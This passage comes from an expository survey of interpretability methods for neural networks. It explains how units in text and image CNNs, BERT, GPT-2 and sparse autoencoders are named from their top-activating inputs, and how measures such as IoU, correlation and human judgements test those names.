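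The ranking still picks out useful words. A new network trained on only the top 5% of the vocabulary (1,169 words) reached 84.4%, compared with 85.3% for all the words and 64.3% for a random 5%. Some of the 20-point difference may arise because most words in any vocabulary are rare, so a random selection leaves many reviews nearly empty. A fairer comparison would use random words that are about as frequent as the top-ranked ones.

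### Extensions since 2018

No replication of the 2018 study seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The published code covers the thresholds, slot scores and clusters, but Jacovi and colleagues note that it does not derive negative n-grams, so anyone repeating that part has to write their own code. Recent related work mostly changes the network to make it easier to interpret. *Corpus-driven analysis using Convolutional Neural Networks with Multi-Head Attention*, a 2025 paper for humanities researchers, combines convolution with the attention mechanism of newer language models.

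Ayers, Sanford and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering influential text using convolutional neural networks*, use filters to find phrases that affect how people react to a text, such as phrases that get a social media post censored. Social scientists could then test those phrases in a controlled experiment. A training penalty discourages filters from responding to the same n-grams, so each filter is more likely to get its own label. Ayers and colleagues interpret the trained filters much as earlier researchers did, using each filter's top phrases and its weights in the last layer.

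Ayers and colleagues use word vectors from BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector depending on the surrounding text. The sum over slots is still exact, but each slot score now applies to only one occurrence of a word. Replacing *really* with *not* also changes the vectors of the neighbouring words, so all three slot scores change, and a table of scores for each word in the vocabulary can no longer describe the filter. Ayers and colleagues also point out that nobody can confirm that the context a person has in mind when reading a phrase matches the context its vectors encode.

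## Naming units by the inputs that excite them most

In a deeper network, a table of slot scores can't give a unit's response to every possible input, so researchers run a sample of texts or images through the network and record the unit's activation on each. They then look at the few items with the highest activations and name the unit after whatever those items have in common. Kalchbrenner and colleagues named their "positive" and "too" detectors this way in 2014, from five phrases each.

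The procedure takes little computation and works on any network, but it uses very little of the data. In a collection the size of Elec (225,000 reviews), the top ten are 0.004% of the total. Applying the name to the unit in general assumes that it also fits the rest of the collection and texts from elsewhere. Researchers have tested both assumptions and found that they often fail.

### Matching image units to a catalogue of concepts

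Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the person who looks at the list with a measurement. They assembled images labelled with 1,197 visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, with most of the concepts outlined pixel by pixel. A unit in an image CNN slides over the picture much as a text filter slides over a sentence, and gives a score at every position. For each unit $k$, Bau and colleagues find the threshold that only 0.5% of its scores exceed over the whole collection. The positions above the threshold form a region $M_k(\mathbf{x})$ in each image $\mathbf{x}$. If $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the match between unit and concept is the area the two regions share, divided by the area they cover together:

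$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

This measure is called intersection over union (IoU). Each unit is named after its best-matching concept and counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two equally large regions can reach it by sharing less than 8% of their area. But unlike a list of top images, IoU penalises misses, because any part of a labelled object that the unit fails to mark adds to the denominator.

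Bau and colleagues checked the names with paid raters. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image network they had trained to recognise kinds of places, raters accepted a human-written description for 194 of 256 units. For these units, a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions and 71% of the automatic ones. In the first layer, raters accepted only 37% of the automatic names. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, sorts the 194 units by type: 114 for objects, 23 for textures, 21 for scenes, 16 for parts of objects, 12 for colours and 8 for materials. But the raters judged each name against the unit's 15 top images, so they confirmed only that it fitted the images that excited the unit most.

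Three years later, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran a stricter check in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, using a larger network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit responded to airplanes, although nobody had labelled airplanes in the training pictures. They tested this unit on ImageNet, a separate collection with 1,000 classes of object, two of which are airplanes. A threshold on the unit's activation separated airplanes from everything else with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on airplanes and on everything else.

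That is good evidence that the unit's response is related to airplanes, because the pictures are new and come from its whole range of responses, but it is weaker evidence that the unit detects airplanes. If the unit is right 85.6% of the time both on pictures with airplanes and on pictures without them, and all the classes are equally large, only about one in 85 pictures above the threshold shows an airplane.

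The 2017 study also tested whether single units match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random mixtures seemed just as meaningful as single units. Bau and colleagues replaced AlexNet's 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them, all at right angles to one another. This rotation $Q$ of the units' axes loses no information, because a next layer that first applies the reverse rotation $Q^T$ gives the same output. Yet the number of different concepts that matched at least one mixture was 80% lower than the number for the original units. Smaller rotations caused smaller falls.

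Single units in this network match labelled concepts far more often than arbitrary directions do, but the network's accuracy doesn't depend on this. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers of a similar network, it reached 51.7% accuracy on rotated units and 51.9% on unrotated ones. They also found that for some concepts, such as heads, the top images of a random mixture of units looked highly consistent, even though the mixture had a lower IoU over the whole collection than the best single unit. Someone who saw only the top images would have named the mixture as confidently as the single unit.

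### Repeating a phrase until it fills a sentence

No comparable catalogue existed for text, so in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*, Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) took their candidate concepts from the training sentences. They studied two kinds of deep text CNN that read letters instead of words. The first, VDCNN, has four blocks of layers with 64 to 512 units each. They trained it separately on news stories sorted by topic (AG News), encyclopedia entries sorted by type of subject (DBpedia) and Yelp reviews sorted by sentiment. The second, ByteNet, is a translation network that reads the source text with 15 layers of 1,024 units. They trained it on English and German parliamentary proceedings, and on news in English paired with German, French or Czech, for a total of seven datasets across both networks.

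Where the one-layer text CNN keeps a filter's highest score, Na and colleagues average a unit's activation over all positions in the sentence. If $A_u^l(s)$ is the activation of unit $u$ at position $l$ of sentence $s$, and $Z$ is the number of positions, then

$$a_u(s) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_l A_u^l(s)$$

For each unit, the method takes the ten training sentences with the highest average activation. Software splits these into words, phrases and parts of words. "John hit the balls", for example, yields its four words, "the balls", "hit the balls", the whole sentence, and the pieces *ball* and *-s*. The method then repeats each candidate until it is as long as an average training sentence and feeds this text to the network. The unit's activation is called the degree of alignment between the unit and the candidate. The three candidates with the highest values become the unit's concepts.

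Na and colleagues repeat each candidate to the same length so that longer phrases have no advantage. In an appendix, they describe other measures that they tried and rejected because they favoured long phrases. For example, if one measures how far the activation falls when a phrase is blanked out, "hit the ball" scores higher than "hit" simply because more text is removed.

Many of the resulting names look convincing. One ByteNet unit got *what*, *who* and *where*, another got *sure*, *know* and *aware*, and a VDCNN unit got the years 1999, 1969 and 1992. Since *sure* and *know* have no letters in common, spelling alone can't explain why the same unit got both.

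To test the names, Na and colleagues define a unit's selectivity:

$$\text{Sel}_u = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\max_{s} a_u(s) - \min_{s} a_u(s)}$$

Here $\mu_+$ is the unit's average activation on a test set, and $\mu_-$ is its average on training sentences that contain none of its three concepts. The bottom of the fraction is the unit's full range over the training sentences. Na and colleagues compare four test sets:

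- the concepts repeated to sentence length
- each concept once, on its own
- training sentences that contain at least one of the concepts
- training sentences picked at random

On all seven datasets, the repeated concepts had the highest average selectivity by a clear margin. Single concepts and sentences containing them came next, and random sentences came last, close to zero. The order stayed the same when each unit had one, five or ten concepts instead of three.

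### Why some of this success was guaranteed

The result for repeated text is partly circular. Its $\mu_+$ is the average degree of alignment of three concepts, which Na and colleagues picked because they had the highest degrees of alignment. Suppose a unit's ten sentences yield 300 candidates, and its activations on the repeated candidates are random noise from a bell curve. The top three will still average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. The random sentences were not selected this way, so they are not a fair comparison.

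Sentences that contain a concept are a better test, because they are natural text. But they include the sentences that the candidate concepts came from. If a phrase occurs only once in the training data, its average is the unit's activation on a single sentence, which is one of the ten that excite the unit most. Na and colleagues recognise this bias and so don't use the measure to choose concepts, but they do use it to evaluate them. They could have avoided the problem by choosing the concepts on one half of the sentences and measuring selectivity on the other.

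Repeated text is also unlike anything in the training data, and averaging over positions gives it a built-in advantage. Consider the simplest possible unit, for which every word $w$ has a fixed contribution $c(w)$ and the activation is the average contribution. For a sentence of $n$ words,

$$a_u(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} c(w_i) \le \max_i c(w_i) = a_u(r)$$

where $r$ repeats the word with the highest contribution. If the contributions are 5, 1, 0, 0 and −1, the sentence scores 1 and the repeated word scores 5. An average can never exceed its largest member, so this holds even if the contributions are random numbers. The units of VDCNN and ByteNet combine neighbouring letters through several layers and needn't obey the inequality exactly, but we should expect them to lean the same way.

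This weakens the study's most striking result, that more than 90% of units are interpretable in every layer and on every dataset. Na and colleagues count a unit as interpretable, roughly, if one of its repeated concepts excites it more than its top training sentences do. The simple unit above meets this standard whenever its best sentence contains two words with different contributions, regardless of what it has learned. A comparison with an untrained network would show how much of the 90% comes from training, but neither the study nor its appendices include one. The "random" test set doesn't provide this comparison because it consists of random sentences fed to the trained network.

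Na and colleagues also asked why some concepts belong to many units and others to none. In the last layer of the AG News network, the number of units per concept had a correlation of 0.732 with the number of training texts containing the concept, and 0.492 with the concept's effect on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They estimated this effect by overwriting the concept with meaningless characters. The printed formula subtracts the loss after overwriting from the loss before, which would give useful concepts negative values, so the order must be reversed to match their interpretation. They conclude that the units learn frequent concepts and concepts that matter for the task.

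Both correlations may be real, but the method would tend to produce them even if they weren't. A word that occurs in 10% of sentences has a 65% chance of appearing in at least one of ten randomly chosen sentences and so becoming a candidate, while a word that occurs in 0.1% of them has a 1% chance. Frequency also affects the second correlation, because the effect on the loss is averaged over all training sentences, and overwriting a word changes nothing in sentences that don't contain it. A frequent word therefore gets a larger effect than an equally useful rare one. The study does not separate the influence of frequency from that of usefulness.

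### One neuron, four collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the same BERT model, without further training, on four collections of text: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other sentences from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. BERT's last layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron.

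On the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked what particular songs mean. On the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported historical events. In the novels, they described people taking documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie out of pockets and bags. A reader who saw only one of these lists would have named the neuron confidently.

To see how general this was, two annotators read each set of ten sentences and noted whether the sentences shared a pattern. Each set contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 neurons), or random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

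| Sentences shown | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The sentences that excite a neuron most clearly have more in common than random ones. But the patterns for a neuron changed with the collection, and each neuron had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. That figure is rough because it comes from only five to eight sets of neuron sentences per collection.

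The row for random directions is the strongest evidence against the method. Annotators found patterns for random directions as often as for neurons, even though a random direction has no role in the network that a name could describe. A clear pattern in the top ten inputs is therefore almost no evidence that a BERT neuron represents anything.

This seems to contradict the rotation test, in which random directions did much worse than units. Part of the explanation may be that ReLU acts on each unit separately in the image network, which gives the units' own axes a special role, whereas BERT's last layer has no such step. The measures also differ, since Network Dissection compares a unit with a concept over a whole collection of images, while Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw ten sentences. The mixture that seemed to detect heads shows that the two kinds of evidence can conflict even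 within one image network.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three sources. One is that each collection covers only a small part of the language. A simple classifier could identify with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, using only the 768 numbers BERT produced for it. The collections therefore occupy different regions of BERT's embedding space, and the sentences furthest along a direction in one region may have nothing in common with those furthest along it in another.

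This explains why the pattern changes, but not why a pattern appears. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute that to local coherence, meaning that BERT places similar sentences close together. These sentences get similar scores on every direction, meaningful or not, so when one question about a song ranks at the top of a list, similar questions tend to rank there too. Similar n-grams likewise get similar scores on any filter of a text CNN.

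To test this explanation, they compared the distances among a direction's top ten sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. If a top-ten list is a local cluster, the two sets of distances should be similar. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement was 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0004). But both figures are very low, so they give little support to the stronger claim that the patterns come "primarily" from local clusters.

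A few odd sentences also appear in many neurons' top-ten lists. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from all the others filled 48% of the places in these lists, and one question about a line in a Dr. Dre song appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. But the illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues left such sentences out.

The last source is the six annotators, whose rates ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set. Some of the patterns may reflect the annotator more than the sentences.

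BERT's directions may still have stable meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a concept can be present. A global concept becomes steadily more common along some direction from any starting point in the space. A dataset-level concept does so only within one dataset. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no corresponding direction.

To look for the first two, they divided each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, 1.7% of neuron-word pairs would show a steady trend, because only 2 of the 120 possible orders of five numbers are steady. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of pairs showed one. Most of these trends did not carry over to the other collections, but about 1.6% of pairs had a steady trend in the same direction in all four. If the trends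 were unrelated across collections, this figure would be about 0.06%, based on the rate in each collection.

BERT has some global directions, but they mostly involve words like *can*, *is*, *are* and *was*. These words have little to do with the song questions or business cards that a person notices in a top-ten list.

### Below the top of the range

A name that fits the pictures that excite a unit most can fail for pictures that excite it less, even within the same collection. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, examined one AlexNet unit's responses to all 721,536 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly. Of the 60 pictures that excited the unit most, 59 show Monarch butterflies. The unit easily meets an earlier study's criterion for an object detector, which was that more than 75% of a unit's top 60 pictures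 show the same thing.

But the collection has 1,241 pictures of Monarchs, so the 60 pictures that excite the unit most contain less than 5% of them. The other Monarchs are spread over the unit's whole range of activation, and 72 do not activate it at all. At the threshold that best separates Monarchs from other pictures, about 99% of the pictures above it show something else. That figure is high partly because Monarchs are rare. Even if a unit caught every Monarch and wrongly responded to just 1% of the other pictures, 85% of its responses would be false alarms. But the rarity of Monarchs does not explain why the unit misses some of them. Gale and colleagues conclude that it responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarch pictures than in others.

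Three units, each in a different network, had the highest Network Dissection scores for buses. None reached the 75% standard, and one had no buses among its top 60 images. A unit can therefore pass one test for detecting buses and completely fail another.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) examined language model neurons over their full range of activation. They ran labelled texts, such as news stories on four topics, through BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model, and plotted each neuron's values for each topic. A neuron's values for one topic roughly formed a bell curve. The curves for different topics overlapped only a little in the neurons that responded most to a topic, but heavily in weakly responding neurons and in early layers.

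One Llama neuron responded mainly to science and technology stories. Those near the middle of its activation range were about microprocessors. Those near the top mixed technology with business, such as one about subscription plans for wireless internet, and those near the bottom touched on sport or world affairs. If this neuron is typical, the top inputs used to name a unit are borderline cases, and the best examples of its concept lie in the middle of its range. Haider and colleagues illustrate the effect with a few selected neurons, so it's unclear how common it is.

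One proposal is to attach each concept to a range of a neuron's activations instead of to the whole neuron. If a neuron's values for a concept have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the range runs from $\mu - 2.5\sigma$ to $\mu + 2.5\sigma$. A test of this idea set neurons to zero only when their values fell inside the range for one topic, then measured how well the model still recognised all the topics. In GPT-2, accuracy fell by 85 percentage points on the chosen topic and by 6 on the others. Setting the same neurons to zero regardless of their values lowered accuracy by 87 and 16 points respectively. In Llama, however, accuracy on the other topics still fell by 48 points with the range method, compared with 66 when the neurons were set to zero regardless of their values.

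The width of the ranges probably explains part of this damage. If two topics have equally wide curves with means two standard deviations apart, the first topic's range also contains 69% of the second topic's values. The method also needs texts already sorted by concept, so it can locate only labeled concepts within a neuron.

Most naming at scale still starts from the inputs that excite a unit most, and language models now write many of the labels. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), the labels on Neuronpedia, a public platform with descriptions of units, appear to come from a method that gives a language model a handful of top samples with the activation marked on each word. A newer method draws 15 samples at random from the top 1,000, which adds some variety but still leaves out 99.9% of a collection of a million passages. Haider and colleagues mention a method by Kopf and colleagues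 (2025) that first sorts a neuron's top inputs into clusters and then has a language model describe each cluster. A neuron can then have several names, like the filter whose n-grams Jacovi and colleagues split into praise and "go wrong".

Other proposals keep the usual way of finding a name but test it afterwards. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises studies in which raters compare a label only with a neuron's top inputs, because this leaves the lower activations untested. It instead measures the correlation between label and activation over all inputs. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) adds a step that checks a proposed label against the neuron's activations. Such tests can expose a name that fits only the highest activations, but their results still depend on the collection of inputs. For example, a correlation over every Quora question would not show how neuron 221 responds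 to a novel.

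## Scoring the names: automatic measures and human judges

A unit's name is in effect a prediction about which inputs will activate the unit. To test it, researchers need a set of inputs, the unit's activation on each, and a decision about whether the name applies to each. They have done this in such different ways that their results are hard to compare. Some asked crowd workers whether a name fitted the images that activated the unit most, some used images with labelled pixels, and some had a language model guess the activations from the name. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) showed that the evaluations in 19 earlier studies fit a single scheme, and then tested the formulas those evaluations used.

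### Two columns of numbers

In this scheme, the activation vector lists the unit's activation on each input. The concept vector has a 1 for each input the label applies to and a 0 for the rest, though entries can also be fractions, such as the share of raters who said yes. People, a labelled dataset or another model can supply the concept vector's entries. The label's score is computed only from these two vectors, so it can measure how the unit responds and how well its responses match the label, but not whether the network uses the unit.

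Many formulas count a unit as active on an input if its activation passes a threshold. If $A$ is the set of active inputs and $C$ the set to which the label applies, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

Recall here is the share of active inputs that contain the concept, and precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit. These definitions treat the label as a prediction of the unit's behaviour. Treating the unit as a detector of the concept instead would swap the two terms. Bau and colleagues' raters measured recall, as defined here, when they compared names with a unit's 15 top images.

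Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical unit is active on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet".

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets perfect recall because all three active pictures show animals. Three other animals leave the unit inactive, which lowers precision and IoU to 0.5 but doesn't affect recall. Precision doesn't penalize names that are too narrow, so "dog" and "cat" both get perfect precision. IoU is the only one of the three measures on which "pet" alone scores highest.

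### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that alter the correct concept vector for a unit. The missing-labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s roughly doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad. A usable measure should score the altered vector lower than the correct one in both tests.

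They ran the tests on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly and on real units from vision and language models. A measure passed if the score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every version of both tests. The table gives the percentage of real units for which the score fell.

| Measure | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
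| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |

Of 18 measures, five passed:

- correlation
- cosine similarity, which resembles correlation but doesn't subtract the averages first
- IoU
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds

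Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active on exactly 50 of 100,000 texts and the label applies to the same 50. If the label is then wrongly applied to 50 more texts, accuracy, the share of texts on which label and unit agree, falls only from 100% to 99.95%, which is too little to count. AUC, the chance that a random active input ranks above a random inactive one, with ties counting half, also barely changes, because 99.95% of the inactive texts still have no label. IoU, however, falls from 1 to 0.5. Sparse autoencoders are designed so that each latent is active on few inputs, which makes their labels especially prone to this problem.

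The last row of the table matters because many researchers have sampled inputs this way. To save money, they compute the correlation on a small sample, half drawn from the inputs that activate the unit most and half drawn at random. The random half seldom contains a rare concept, so the result depends mainly on the top inputs, as recall does. Correlation passes both tests when computed over a uniform sample but fails when computed over this one.

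Passing is a minimum requirement, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that cosine similarity depends on a unit's average activation. In the pet example, the cosine is 1 for "pet" and 0.71 for "animal". If we add 1 to every activation, so that pets score 2 and the other animals 1, the cosine becomes 0.89 for "pet" and 0.95 for "animal", and the wrong label scores higher. The correlation with "pet" is still 1. A text CNN filter's scores have no natural zero before ReLU, for the same reasons that the signs of slot scores are arbitrary, so correlation is the safer choice for filters.

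Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the measures on units whose concepts they knew, such as the output units of a classifier. On a scale where 1 means every correct pairing of unit and label outscores every wrong one, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU and F1 0.81, and recall 0.67. Precision still averaged 0.80 despite failing the missing-labels test, probably because few of the wrong labels in this comparison were narrower versions of the right one.

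### What a filter's top n-grams leave out

These results mean that a list of a text CNN filter's top n-grams can't show that the filter's label is too broad. The Elec filter that gives "'m really pleased" a score of 9.50 could be labeled "statements of feeling", and every phrase at the top of its list might fit. "'m really upset" is also a statement of feeling, but it scores 3.31, below the filter's threshold, so it won't appear on any list limited to n-grams that activate the filter.

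To find such cases, one has to collect n-grams that fit the label and look up their scores. This is unusually easy for a one-layer text CNN because the table of slot scores gives the score of any n-gram. Someone only has to decide which n-grams fit. Jacovi and colleagues' search for negative n-grams finds some of these cases, but it can miss statements of feeling worded quite differently from the filter's top phrases.

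A longer list of phrases does help reveal labels that are too narrow. For the Yelp filter with the "go wrong" cluster, the label "detects praise" has a recall of at most 83% on the longer list if no phrase in that cluster counts as praise, but its recall could be 100% on the top few phrases alone.

A label's score also depends on the length of the texts used to test it. If a filter responds to "works great" but not to "lovely colour", "praise" is too broad a label for it. The label's precision would be low on single phrases but probably higher on whole reviews, because a reviewer who praises the colour often says that the product works too, and with max-pooling one such phrase is enough to give the whole review a high activation.

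### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons

In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. To score each label, they had GPT-4 simulate the neuron by predicting from the label how active it would be on each token (a word or piece of a word). The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

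About 1,700 labels, or 0.6%, had scores of at least 0.8, and Huang and colleagues tested a random 300 of these. For each label, the smaller model GPT-3.5 wrote 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences, which were used to measure how often the neuron responded when it should. To find responses that the label did not predict, Huang and colleagues searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fitted the label. Over 95% of the test sentences were valid when checked by hand, and they removed the rest.

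Precision averaged 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. So about a third of the words that fitted a label did not activate its neuron, and half of what activated the neuron did not fit the label. The neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to *Wednesday* but not to *Thursday*, and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Labels assigned to random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels are informative.

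The test is strict in one respect, because it counts any activation above zero as a response. GPT-4's scores mostly concern strong activations, and a neuron's weak activations may follow other patterns. A higher threshold might therefore have improved recall, but not precision, because it could only have increased the number of words that fit the label without counting as activating the neuron.

Among these 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's own score. Part of the reason is that all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, but Huang and colleagues also show how a poor label can get a perfect score. GPT-4's score used ten texts, five with the neuron's top activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, but only a text containing "2001" can reveal this. If a proportion $p$ of all texts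 contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is

$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With one text in a thousand, that is 0.5%, so the error goes unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

The labels look even less useful when several neurons are read together. Huang and colleagues trained probes to recognise a label's concept from the neurons whose labels were closest to it in meaning, and compared them with probes trained on random neurons from the same layer. With one neuron, F1 was 0.60 for the labelled neuron and 0.29 for a random one, but with 16 neurons the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. Information about these concepts is evidently so widespread that 16 random neurons provide nearly as much as 16 chosen by label.

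The intervention test used tasks such as completing "The capital of Canada is". Huang and colleagues ranked a layer's neurons by how confidently GPT-4 had linked them to a concept, such as locations, and replaced the values of the top few per cent with those from a different input. On most tasks, replacing neurons chosen by label had no more effect than replacing neurons chosen at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better.

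Choosing neurons by how well their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% by this criterion produced 80% of the whole layer's effect. The layer's neurons therefore carry these concepts in a way that the model uses, but GPT-4's labels were a poor guide to which neurons carry them. No single neuron changed the model's answer on any task, though, so even a perfect label for one neuron might have failed this test. The result is stronger evidence against using the labels to decide which neurons to edit than it is evidence that each label misdescribes its neuron.

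### Newer labels and stricter scoring

Most recent work labels the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, and produces the labels in more varied ways. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes software agents that propose a label, test it on the latent's real activations and revise it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains part of a language model to turn a latent's direction into a description without any example texts. But its main score is agreement with existing Neuronpedia labels, after filtering, and the paper acknowledges that this isn't the same as being correct. If the reference labels are too broad, the new ones can score well by being too broad as well.

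*SAEExplainer* (2026) checks labels by writing new texts from them and measuring the latent's activation. Texts written from one latent's Neuronpedia label, "web development instructions", did not activate it at all, while texts written from its new label, which named the programming language Dart, activated it strongly. Another latent's existing label was "third-person singular verbs", and its new label is the word "Hates" in film titles.

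Texts written from a label can show that the label is too broad, which a list of top inputs can't do. However, a label that is too narrow can still score very well, because the texts test whether the latent responds to what the label describes, but not what else it responds to. If the second latent also responded to "Hates" in song titles, texts about films would not reveal it. Oikarinen and colleagues make the same criticism of all scores based on generated inputs.

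Scoring methods still vary in quality. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studies crosscoders, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. In it, the model GPT-4o judges each label on 10 top-activating tokens and 15 random ones. Scoring on this kind of sample failed the extra-labels test. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a form of simulation in which a model rates how well each token of a text fits the label, on a scale of up to ten levels. The score is the correlation between these ratings and the activations, and it passes both tests if the texts are a fair sample.

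*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter procedure. One model writes a label from up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the latent's active range. A different model then tests the label on separate texts: up to 50 on which the latent is active, up to 50 on which it is inactive, and up to 50 more on which it is inactive but a latent with a similar direction is active. The last group makes the test much harder because its texts are far more likely than random ones to be near misses. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", for example, the chance that 50 random texts include such a near miss is only about 5%.

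Even a careful score on fair samples measures only how well a label fits a unit. Labels for units in transformers with random weights can score about as well as labels for those in trained transformers, so a good fit alone doesn't show that the network learned the concept.

### Human judges and a text CNN

People play two roles in these evaluations. They may supply the concept vector by deciding whether a phrase is praise or a picture shows a pet, or they may judge a whole explanation by rating it or trying to use it. Among the studies discussed here, *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) reports the largest set of results of the second kind on text CNNs. It evaluates explanations of single predictions, which list the words or n-grams that supposedly decided the prediction, rather than names for filters.

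Their networks had 150 filters, 50 for each of three widths, and an extra layer between pooling and the output. One sorted Amazon reviews by sentiment and the other sorted abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. The extra layer ruled out Jacovi and colleagues' thresholds, which require a single last layer, so these were not among the nine methods:

- Two baselines picked random words or random n-grams.
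- LIME deleted words from the text in thousands of combinations and fitted a simple model to the changes in the prediction.
- LRP and DeepLIFT, each in a word and an n-gram version, traced the output back through the layers to the words.
- Grad-CAM-Text multiplied each pooled score by the output's sensitivity to it.
- Decision trees imitated the layers after pooling and listed the n-grams behind the scores they used.

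For the reviews, 367 crowd workers judged the explanations, with three answering each question. For the abstracts, 121 people with degrees or postgraduate study in relevant subjects did the judging. Each task used 100 texts per dataset, half of which the network had misclassified. A right answer scored 1 if the judge was confident and 0.5 if unsure, and a wrong answer scored −1 or −0.5 in the same way.

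In the first task, participants saw a text with the evidence of two networks highlighted, one well trained and one worse, and chose the more reasonable network. In the second, they saw only three pieces of evidence and guessed the class. A guess was correct if it matched the network's prediction, even if that prediction was wrong. The third task used the network's low-confidence predictions. Participants saw each prediction and the evidence for and against it, and guessed the text's true class without reading the text. The table gives average scores, first for the reviews and then for the abstracts.

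| Method | Better network | Predicted class | True class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random n-grams | 0.02 / −0.12 | 0.12 / 0.29 | −0.01 / 0.02 |
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| LRP, n-grams | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 / −0.03 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.05 / 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 / −0.13 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.10 / −0.11 |

Several methods conveyed the predicted class well, including for texts the network had misclassified, where LIME scored 0.64 on both datasets. None helped much in identifying the worse network. On the reviews, no method was significantly better than random highlighting, and the raters' agreement was about 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the abstracts, LRP with n-grams scored 0.24 when both networks were right, but about zero when both were wrong.

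In the third task, participants mostly followed the network's predictions. With random n-grams as evidence, they scored 0.54 on reviews the network had classified correctly and −0.55 on the others. Evidence from decision trees changed these scores only to 0.60 and −0.40. Good evidence sometimes helped. For example, the network misclassified one computer science abstract as physics, but LRP's evidence for physics included "derive policy gradients", and the participant recognised the true subject.

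### Understandable or faithful

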